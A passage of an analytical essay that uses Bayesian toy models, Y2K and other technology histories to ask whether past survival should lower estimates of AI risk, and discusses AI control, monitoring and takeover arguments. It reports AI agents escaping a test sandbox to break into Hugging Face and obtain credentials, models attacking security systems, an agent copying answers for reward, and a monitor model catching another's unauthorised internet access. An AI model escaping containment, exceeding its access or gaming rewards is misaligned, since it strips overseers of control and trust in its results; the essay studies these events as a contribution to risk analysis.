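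It is harder to say whether the whole sum was worth spending, because hardly anyone checked. Quiggin notes that Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. According to *A precautionary tale* (2002), the most common defence of the spending was that it was worthwhile "just to be on the safe side". Some of the money also went on new equipment that organisations would have bought later anyway.

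A hypothetical company shows how both sides could be right. It has 1,000 computer systems, and each costs $50,000 to repair. Ten of them would each cause $10 million of damage if they failed, and the other 990 would each cause $1,000. Repairing everything costs $50 million and prevents about $101 million of damage, so the programme pays for itself. But $49.5 million of that money goes to repairing the 990 systems, which prevents less than $1 million of damage.

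The company could avoid this waste only if it knew which ten systems mattered. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin wrote in a blog post, also called *Y2K*, that hardly anyone had changed their mind. A reader who had worked on a repair project replied that a team could check 100 systems and find nothing, then find a fault in the next one that might be trivial or far-reaching. Quiggin answered that the repairs had worked for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, but that the same approach had wasted a lot of other people's time and money. His criticism is strongest for money spent in 1999, when organisations could learn from other people's tests.

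Writers cite the year 2000 problem both to support warnings about AI and to question them. The February 2026 essay about people who keep saving the world treats the problem as a real danger that those people removed, and warns readers not to make the same mistake about AI. Pinker's joke about elephant repellent comes from *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a chapter that also dismisses fears of superintelligent AI. He points out that countries and small businesses that did nothing had no problems either, and takes the episode as a reminder of how easily people believe in technological doom. He adds that the episode doesn't make every warning a false alarm.

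The essay is right that programmers fixed a real fault, but that alone doesn't justify all the money spent. Pinker has good evidence that popular fears were exaggerated, but his comparison doesn't account for the repaired software that unprepared businesses received from their suppliers.

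## How each reading changes the estimate for AI

Writers who cite the year 2000 problem in arguments about AI rarely say how much surviving it should change an estimate of the danger from AI. A calculation with invented numbers can show when the survival record should change that estimate.

### Ten technologies in two possible worlds

In two hypothetical worlds, humanity has lived through ten feared technologies. A catastrophe means a disaster that kills a large share of the world's population but leaves survivors to record it. In the low-hazard world, each technology had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and nobody did anything about it, so h = 0.02 and m = 0. In the containment world, each had a 40% chance and people removed 95% of that risk, so h = 0.40 and m = 0.95. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real technology.

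The realised risk is 2% per technology in both worlds, so each has the same chance of surviving all ten, 0.98¹⁰ or about 82%. If the two worlds were equally likely at the start, they are therefore still equally likely after ten survivals.

AI is the eleventh technology. If people reduce its dangers as effectively as they reduced the earlier ones, the risk is 2% in either world, so it doesn't matter which reading of the past is right. If nobody tries to reduce them, the risk is 2% in the low-hazard world and 40% in the other, or 21% on average if the two worlds are equally likely. Even someone who is 90% sure of the low-hazard world should put the risk without mitigation at 5.8%, and about two thirds of that comes from the world they consider unlikely. They would have to be more than 97% sure to get the figure below 3%.

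Mitigation might also work only partly for AI. If it is half as effective, it removes 47.5% of the hazard instead of 95%. The risk in the containment world is then 21%, and the estimate at even odds is 11.5%.

### Technologies that nobody restrained

The record becomes informative if people made less effort to contain some technologies than others. If three of the ten technologies had no mitigation in either world, the chance of surviving all three is 0.98³, or 94%, in the low-hazard world and 0.60³, or 22%, in the containment world. Survival of the other seven is equally likely in both worlds, so it doesn't affect the odds. The three survivals favour low hazard by about 4.4 to 1, which raises the probability of the low-hazard world from 50% to 81% and lowers the risk from AI without mitigation from 21% to about 9%.

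| Confidence in the low-hazard world | Mitigation as good as in the past | Half as effective | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 11.5% | 21% |
| 81% | 2% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Each survival without mitigation multiplies the odds in favour of low hazard by about 1.6. If all ten technologies had gone without mitigation, the odds would be about 135 to 1, and the risk from unmitigated AI would be 2.3%.

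Few technologies in the real record were unrestrained, so three out of ten is a generous assumption. The best example of one is probably recombinant DNA after the NIH relaxed its rules.

### Confounding by indication

People tend to restrain the technologies that look dangerous, so the ones they leave alone were probably safer to begin with.

Medical researchers call this problem *confounding by indication*. An indication is the reason for giving a treatment, and Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* explains that this reason may cause an outcome that researchers wrongly attribute to the treatment. For example, diabetics with high blood pressure who took diuretics were more likely to die of heart disease than those who did not. But doctors had tended to give the drugs to sicker patients, and randomised trials later showed that diuretics reduced these deaths. Similarly, restrictions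 on technology can look useless if people impose them only on the most dangerous technologies.

This bias can leave the three unrestrained cases with no value as evidence. If people left those technologies alone because they could see that each had a hazard of only 2%, the chance of surviving all three is 94% in the containment world too. The odds between the two worlds stay even, and the risk from AI without mitigation stays at 21%. If people judged less well and each had a hazard of 10%, the chance of surviving all three in the containment world would be 73%. Confidence in the low-hazard world would then rise to only 56%, and the estimate for AI would fall to about 19%, assuming that AI resembles the seven technologies people restrained.

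The strength of the bias depends on how well people can recognise danger in advance, and they are far from perfect at it. Manufacturers used CFCs for more than forty years because the chemicals seemed ideal, and biologists restricted gene splicing that turned out to be mostly harmless. If people were no better than chance at choosing what to restrain, the original odds of 4.4 to 1 would not change.

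Researchers can't easily measure the bias even in medicine. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of guidelines for research on drugs, notes that epidemiologists have called the bias "intractable". Doctors choose a treatment mainly according to the risk they expect for each patient, and only they know what they expected. It is no easier to reconstruct what a regulator expected in the 1970s.

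Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of a treatment. Catalog of Bias gives the example of the influenza vaccine, which looks more effective than it is when the people who choose vaccination are healthier than those who don't. Technology regulation could look more effective than it is in the same way, because countries that regulate carefully are often rich and have good hospitals and well-trained engineers. These advantages would reduce the harm from an accident even if the regulations did nothing.

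Nobody can run a randomised trial of treaties, but some of the other methods medicine uses to identify causes can be applied to them. Catalog of Bias describes a study in which people who took drugs to reduce stomach acid had more cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers grouped patients by their reason for taking the drugs. Only some of these reasons were themselves linked to cancer, but cancer was more common in every group, which suggested that the drugs were responsible.

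Historians could similarly sort technologies by why people left them unrestrained. The bias is probably strong for gene splicing, because the NIH relaxed its rules partly on evidence of safety. It should be weaker for the polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, because nobody knew about the virus, and for the return to CFC-11, because the foam makers wanted to save money. The vaccine did no visible harm, but CFC-11 destroys ozone. We would expect this mix of outcomes if some feared technologies are dangerous and others are not.

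*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, recommends comparing a drug with another active treatment and measuring how ill the patients were. For technologies, the nearest equivalent is to compare places that handled the same technology differently, as with the year 2000 repairs. This avoids comparing a dangerous technology with a harmless one, although the places may still differ in how much a failure would harm them.

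### Does AI belong with the other ten?

So far the example has assumed that AI is as hazardous as the past technologies. Engineers make a similar assumption when they judge a new program by a company's good record with old software. *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) examines how much such a record should raise confidence in a new program. In its model, each program has its own chance of failing, drawn from the range for a family of similar programs. The success of earlier programs is evidence about the new one only through what it shows about the family. Even an excellent record raised confidence in the new program only modestly.

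In one simple version of Littlewood and Wright's model, past success is most informative to someone who starts out certain that every program has the same chance of failing, but unsure which of two values that chance takes. They call this combination of beliefs "rather absurd". The two-world example makes the same assumption about technologies, so it exaggerates how much we can learn about AI from history.

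A more realistic version lets technologies differ within each world. In a mild world, a quarter of technologies have a hazard of 40% and the rest have 2%. In a harsh world, three quarters have a hazard of 40% and the rest have 2%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the risk from AI without mitigation again starts at 21%. The chance of surviving three randomly chosen technologies without mitigation is 69% in the mild world and 34% in the harsh one, so surviving all three makes the mild world only about twice as likely as the harsh one. The estimate for AI falls to about 18%, compared with 9% in the simpler version, because AI could be one of the dangerous technologies even in a mild world.

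We may also doubt that AI belongs to the same family at all. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, considered an old system that somebody replaces with a new one they believe to be at least as good. If the old system's chance of failure is p, and the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse is c, the new one's expected chance of failure is at most

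1 − (1 − p)c

If the record implies a 2% risk (p) and we are 90% confident that AI is comparable (c), the upper limit on the risk is 11.8%. At 50% confidence, it is 51%. These are upper limits, not forecasts, because they allow for the possibility that a new system worse than the old one is certain to fail. Even so, a 10% doubt about whether AI is comparable adds almost 10 percentage points to the limit, about five times the 2% risk from the record.

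Littlewood and colleagues add that similarity is often hard to demonstrate, especially for software. They think the argument is most reasonable when a new system replaces an old one that did the same job in the same place, such as the safety system of a particular nuclear plant. AI does not meet that condition, because it does not do the same job as earlier technologies such as the hydrogen bomb or the refrigerator.

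People who expect AI to be less dangerous than earlier technologies can argue that the feared systems may never exist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this a "technical plateau" in *AI Survival Stories*. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and companies may run out of human writing to train their systems on. LeCun and Pinker would add that even a very intelligent machine need not want power. If these arguments are right, the hazard of AI could be lower than that of nuclear weapons, which exist and which governments built to destroy cities.

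On the other side, people can argue that no earlier technology could pursue its own goals or improve its own design. Cappelen and colleagues think advanced AI systems would probably come into conflict with people, because most goals require scarce resources and because people will try to keep control. They also point out that the systems needn't be smarter than humans to be dangerous, if millions of them run much of the economy and many weapons. On this view, AI could be more dangerous than any technology in the sample.

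These objections don't cancel out. In the simple example with three unrestrained technologies, the risk without mitigation was about 9%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI resembles the past technologies, a 25% chance that it is harmless and a 25% chance that its risk without mitigation is 80%. The average risk then rises to about 25%, because the harmless case is only 9 points below the original estimate, while the dangerous case is about 71 points above it.

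Cappelen and colleagues avoid the problem of resemblance by leaving the historical record out of their estimate. They consider four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, governments might ban it, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%.

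The technical plateau lowers the hazard, h, while bans and oversight raise the mitigation, m. The remaining possibility, that AI's goals are compatible with our survival, lowers h if it happens without effort and raises m if engineers have to work for it. If they do have to work for it, the 6.25% estimate corresponds to h = 0.50 and m = 0.875, a higher hazard and weaker mitigation than in the containment world. But Cappelen and colleagues estimate a broader risk, since they consider several thousand years and count a severe loss of human autonomy as doom.

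They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5% and that 90% confidence in every layer is unreasonable. Their method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it relies on four uncertain forecasts about things that have never happened, instead of one doubtful comparison with past technologies.

### Luck as a third world

The example also assumes a realised risk of 2%, and ten survivals can't establish a figure that low. *Laplace's rule of succession* estimates the chance of an event from past trials by adding one to the number of times it happened and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. After ten technologies and no catastrophe, it gives a risk of 1/12, or about 8%, for the eleventh.

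Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply the same rule to natural disasters. Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries, so the chance that nature will wipe us out in the next one is at most about 1%. They call the calculation naive but think it reasonable for nature, which has changed little in 10,000 years. They do not offer the same reassurance about dangers people create, such as engineered diseases or AI.

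A clean record puts an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show how far below that limit the risk is. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point about arguments that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. If each of ten technologies had carried a 26% risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been only 5%, so an average realised risk above 26% is unlikely. Any risk between zero and 26% remains plausible, including risks much higher than 2%.

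We can add a third world in which humanity has been lucky. In this world h = 0.20 and m = 0.5, so the realised risk is 10% per technology and the chance of surviving ten is only about 35%. If the three worlds start out equally likely, surviving ten technologies lowers the probability of the luck world from 33% to 18% and raises the other two to 41% each.

Including the possibility that we survived past technologies by luck hardly changes the risk from AI without mitigation, which remains about 21%. But it raises the risk with mitigation as good as in the past from 2% to 3.4%, because past mitigation was never good enough if we survived by luck. Someone who believes that people contained earlier dangers can recommend doing the same again, but if we were lucky, the same effort would leave a 10% risk.

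Surviving technologies that had no mitigation is stronger evidence against containment than against luck. If three of the ten had none, the chance of surviving all three is 51% in the luck world and 22% in the containment world. The probabilities are then 65% for low hazard, 20% for luck and 15% for containment. The risk from AI without mitigation is about 11%, compared with 9% when the estimate included only two worlds.

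All these calculations treat survival as evidence, which is disputed when the disaster would have killed everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the difficulty with a simple model. A catastrophe has a probability P of happening, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that survivors find such a catastrophe in their past is

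PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), the chance that survivors have one in their past is only about 9%. Survivors who estimate the danger from their own history will therefore think it much smaller than it was. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, Q is zero, and anyone alive to check will find none in their past, whatever the value of P.

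Someone who therefore refuses to count survival as evidence should leave all three worlds equally likely, which raises the risk with past-quality mitigation from 3.4% to 4.7%. They also can't use the three unrestrained technologies as evidence that the hazard is low, because anyone able to examine those cases would find that humanity survived them.

Researchers have looked for ways around this problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the Earth's age to set an upper limit on the risk of cosmic disasters. If these were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could happen. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that they are rare. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that we generally can't infer the rate of disasters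 from the date the Earth formed. If the danger to a planet begins only when the planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. In any case, we can't use the Earth's age to judge how dangerous technologies from the past century are.

### Independence and the choice of starting odds

The example treats the ten survivals as independent, but they may share a cause. Decades without a war between the great powers, for instance, could have helped governments control nuclear weapons and cooperate on disease. If a single cause decided the outcome for all three unrestrained technologies, they count as one survival instead of three. The odds in favour of low hazard are then 1.6 to 1, and the estimate for AI without mitigation falls only from 21% to 16%.

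Every estimate also depends on what people believed before they looked at the record. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) models a young civilisation that faces an unknown number of threats. It argues, controversially, that people who find themselves living early in a civilisation should suspect that few civilisations last, since long-lived ones would contain far more people. This reasoning lowers the estimated chance of long-term survival more when people start by expecting more threats. If each threat leaves a 90% chance of survival and we expect one threat on average, the estimate falls only from 91% to 89%. If we expect four, it falls from 71% to 56%.

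Software safety researchers have developed a cautious method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, for handling disagreement about starting beliefs. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the worst prediction consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate such worst cases for the chance that a program will run without failing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors need not assume their tests are independent.

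In the two-world example, this method would let an assessor use a range of probabilities for low hazard instead of a single one. If the assessor could defend only a range of 50% to 90%, the risk from AI without mitigation would be between 5.8% and 21%, and a conservative assessor would report 21%.

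## Whether what made past mitigation work is present for AI

In the containment world of the two-world example, the risk from AI was 2% if people contained it as well as they had contained earlier technologies, and 40% if nobody tried. Anyone who accepts the containment reading therefore needs to know whether the same kind of effort could work for AI.

Six conditions helped people contain earlier dangers: a warning before the harm became irreversible, broad expert agreement about the danger, a supply that depended on a few producers or one scarce material, affordable substitutes, time to respond, and the chance to learn from failures. None of the earlier cases clearly met all six, so people might be able to contain AI without all of them.

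| Condition | An earlier case that met it | An earlier case that did not | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before irreversible harm | Scientists found the ozone hole while the damage could still heal | The 1977 influenza virus was already spreading when scientists identified it | AI systems have broken into companies, with limited damage |
| Agreement among experts | Measurements in 1987 tied the ozone hole to chlorine | Analysts disputed how bad the year 2000 problem would be | Leading researchers disagree about whether AI could kill everyone |
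| Few producers or a bottleneck | Bombs need enriched uranium or something equally scarce | Many laboratories could splice genes | A few companies lead, and rivals follow within months |
| Affordable substitutes | Other chemicals replaced CFCs | Nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does | Companies sell restricted versions of their strongest models |
| Time to respond | Programmers knew the year 2000 deadline long in advance | Petrov had minutes | Estimates run from a few years to many decades |
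| Chance to learn from failures | Engineers studied car crashes | A full nuclear war might leave few people to learn from it | People can learn from small failures, but perhaps not from the largest |

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission about two months earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

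AI therefore met the first condition in this case, but the warning didn't prevent the break-in. Similarly, an engineer's warning about the valve didn't reach the operators in time to prevent the Three Mile Island accident.

If OpenAI is right, it also had safeguards that would have prevented the break-in but had not applied them where they were needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from tests the company ran afterwards that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have worked. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had not monitored all of its internal training and testing as closely as the work it considered most risky.

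The company then ran an experiment that bears on intrinsic hazard, giving models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test in a simulated environment and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without the product safeguards. A newer and more capable model, Astra, never did. For this kind of misbehaviour, the hazard without safeguards was high, and changes in training seem to have reduced it. But OpenAI ran the tests on its own models, and they provide little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

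OpenAI's investigation suggests that the sandbox was only part of the problem, though LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes. Axios reports that in some training runs, agents received rewards after breaking the rules. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and earned full credit. Such rewards can teach agents to break the rules again, and a stronger sandbox would not undo what they had learned.

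After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time a second AI model, which OpenAI had assigned to watch the first, caught it. OpenAI paused training its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The company has also built a control system that can stop any model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system breaks down, the models it governs stop too, as railway crossing gates drop when the power fails.

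Mitigation therefore came too late in July and partly worked in September, when one barrier failed but the next held. The laboratory accidents followed a similar pattern. In both the July and September incidents, however, people could stop the system once they noticed the problem. The people most worried about AI doubt that this will remain true.

### Experts who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, fears that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun calls the idea science fiction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, and ask how confident we should be that humanity can identify the risks correctly.

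Experts also disagree about how likely nuclear war is, yet governments have negotiated arms treaties. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, cites figures from the forecasting site Metaculus in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its response to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. In a separate exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

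Nobody disputes what a hydrogen bomb does to a city, but AI experts disagree about whether the machines Hinton fears can exist and whether they would want to harm us. Still, governments can act without complete agreement. They signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had published the measurements that settled the cause of the ozone hole.

Even the companies that build the most advanced models have disagreed about what to do. In August, OpenAI was holding back some of its training, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model.

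### No equivalent of uranium

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium is their main reason for preferring resilience to restriction. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that a serious attempt at restriction would require governments to control both models that anyone can download and paid access to models that run on a company's own computers. They consider limits on exports of advanced chips a modest measure, but the gap between the best models and those available to the public would still be a few months at most. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. By contrast, governments did not have to rebuild their controls on nuclear weapons every few years.

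Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against the hope of keeping a dangerous ability secret for decades, but weaker against a short delay. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models at any given time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early restrictions could give defenders time to prepare. Restricting access is also partly compatible with strengthening defenses, because people can repair software during the months a restriction lasts.

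AI Futures Project objects to their wider view that people can control AI by ordinary means. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. It agrees that monitoring and access controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but thinks that defending against more advanced AI will be like defending against a foreign intelligence service rather than common criminals. A good password stops most criminals, but a government facing foreign spies must also make sure its own staff are loyal. If the AI systems that defend our computers have goals of their own, they could make a deal with the attacking systems.

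The two sides are partly discussing different dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of resilience mostly concern people who misuse AI, such as hackers, and defenders can use AI against them. The AI Futures Project mostly worries about AI systems that nobody controls. The July break-in supports this worry somewhat, because the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and obtained credentials for a tool meant to detect intruders.

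They also disagree about how carefully people will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, which mostly still use simple statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without formal approval from their hospitals. Doctors can therefore adopt AI even when their hospitals are slow to do so.

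### Two models that companies held back

Companies have several times held back a model they thought too dangerous to release. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Observers dispute whether the company contained a real danger or overstated it with two earlier models. One was GPT-2, a program that writes text, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By then two young researchers had built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

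The full release of GPT-2 resembles the relaxation of the rules on gene splicing, because in both cases people withdrew a precaution and could see what followed. OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 caused no obvious wave of fake news afterwards. This is good evidence that the danger from that model was small, but much weaker evidence about later models, which write far better and which scammers and propagandists have used. OpenAI could also say that it didn't know in February how people would use the model, and that a nine-month delay did little harm.

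Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave around fifty organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. Within weeks they had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in SDA Bocconi's *In the new world, the state of alert is the new normal*. Many heads of corporate security suspected a marketing exercise, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and withholding a model attracts attention.

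In June Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards, and the American government restricted access for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. SDA Bocconi concludes that restricting one model can't manage the danger when others have similar abilities or soon will.

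These tests suggest that Mythos was less exceptional than its reputation implied. But they covered the flaws in one report, not the 10,000 others. The stronger model may also still find flaws much faster, which matters when attackers and defenders are looking for the same ones.

The case for holding back Mythos is easier to check than the case for holding back GPT-2. A software company can confirm that a flaw exists, just as Y2K programmers could set a clock forward and watch a program fail. Nobody could count the fake articles that OpenAI's delay prevented. We still don't know how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used. The benefit also depends on how quickly people install repairs, which they often put off because doing so interrupts work. If companies repaired 500 flaws a week, a ten-week head start would let them fix 5,000 out of 10,000.

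Anthropic may have exaggerated how unusual its model was, as sceptics say, and still have given defenders a useful head start. If no major attack follows, people who already thought the danger was hype can cite another year without one.

### Substitutes and time

CFCs were relatively easy to give up because other chemicals could also keep food cold and make spray cans work. Replacing a dangerous AI system is harder when the same ability makes it both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

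The nearest substitute is a restricted version of the same model. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers lose little. Closer monitoring is also affordable at present. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. These measures make a model safer to use, but the product is still dangerous, and people would depend on the safeguards working. The chemicals that replaced CFCs didn't need such safeguards to protect the ozone layer.

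Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks careful work can keep the risk from AI very small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This applies the containment reading to the future. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligent ones.

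Their disagreement matters more if progress is accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, models would improve as much during a six-month safety study as they used to in a year. The ozone treaty had decades to work, and governments strengthened it twice in its first five years.

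On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead.

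Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company alone knew the original date and will decide when to resume. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and it had sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement. But the post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because it had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much it cost the company or how much it improved safety.

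Amodei says that voluntary steps are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that it was voluntary. The ozone treaty was harder to ignore because its members could refuse to trade with non-members. A company that slows down for safety today gives its competitors a chance to catch up, and the accord does not penalise them for taking it.

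### Checkpoints at which people could intervene

Some people think time is not a serious problem because humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues set out this reasoning, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
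2. People can intervene at each checkpoint.
3. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe.

Pinker's version concerns the first checkpoint. He says that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we shouldn't build one. Others argue that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep us alive until machines could do all of that work.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise that a system would be dangerous before they build it and then agree not to build it. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition gives companies a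 reason to play down the risk.

Part of their conclusion follows from how they define superintelligence, which is a system that greatly exceeds people in almost every field, including planning and persuasion. Such a system would outwit its guards almost by definition. A defender of the argument can reply that companies will build many less capable systems first and can intervene then. The July incident partly supports this reply, because the agents did real damage and people still regained control.

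The same incident counts against the second premise, because it shows that people may not use an opportunity to intervene. On 27 June, OpenAI staff reached a checkpoint, looked at the evidence and let the test continue.

Having several checkpoints is reassuring only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If people had a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all five about once in 400 attempts. But if people failed to recognise that the system was dangerous, they might approve it at all five. With a 30% chance of that mistake, the chance of it getting past all five would be at least 30%.

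Swoboda and colleagues also point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023, and they doubt that companies will act more responsibly when the stakes are higher. The pauses of 2026 weaken this point because they show that companies will sometimes slow down to their own disadvantage. But each company acted alone, for weeks at a time, and two of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. For the argument to hold, companies and governments would have to stop together, perhaps for years, before anything has gone wrong.

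### Learning from failures, and the climber's chalk

Cars and airliners became safer because people survived the early failures and studied them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could make this worse for AI by postponing the first failure until the systems are more powerful. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*.)

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

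1. A serious safety failure will happen, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. If we adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety.

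An invented example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, and the first failure would come in year two without safety measures and in year five with them. The damage would be eight times as great with the measures. If failure is certain even with the measures, they do harm. But if they reduce the chance of any failure to less than one in eight, they lower the expected damage.

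Cappelen and colleagues consider three groups of replies. One group, the optimists, rejects the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which a powerful system doesn't need to do enormous damage. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, they argue, the danger would sometimes get ahead, and it would do more harm the later this happened.

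Others would soften the fall instead of preventing it. The philosophers think this faces the same obstacles, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. But they concede that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber stay up and give her something to grab on the way down, so they could be worthwhile even if she climbed higher. Stronger isolation around AI systems may be such a measure, because it can prevent a break-in and limit how far one spreads.

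A third group looks beyond the first failure. Some think AI's benefits will outweigh its disasters. Others think that if the worst disaster is coming anyway, we should at least prevent the smaller ones before it. Another reply, the closest to the history of technology, is that people learn from failures and may learn more from a serious one. The philosophers answer that the same reasoning applies to every new climb, and that institutions may spread the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI.

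This answer works for the climber, who can't get far up the rock without chalk however often she tries. But after an unsafe system causes a small disaster, the company or a competitor can still build a more powerful one. The case for refusing safety measures therefore depends on the small disaster making people stop or take more care. Otherwise, the large disaster still happens later, in addition to the small one.

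People can also learn without a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so it doesn't count as a failure under the philosophers' definition, but it led OpenAI to change its training, monitoring and security. OpenAI then restarted its largest training run. The episode gives the third premise some support, because the safeguards allowed OpenAI to continue toward a more powerful model, but it doesn't support the first, because the lessons may have made a deadly failure less likely.

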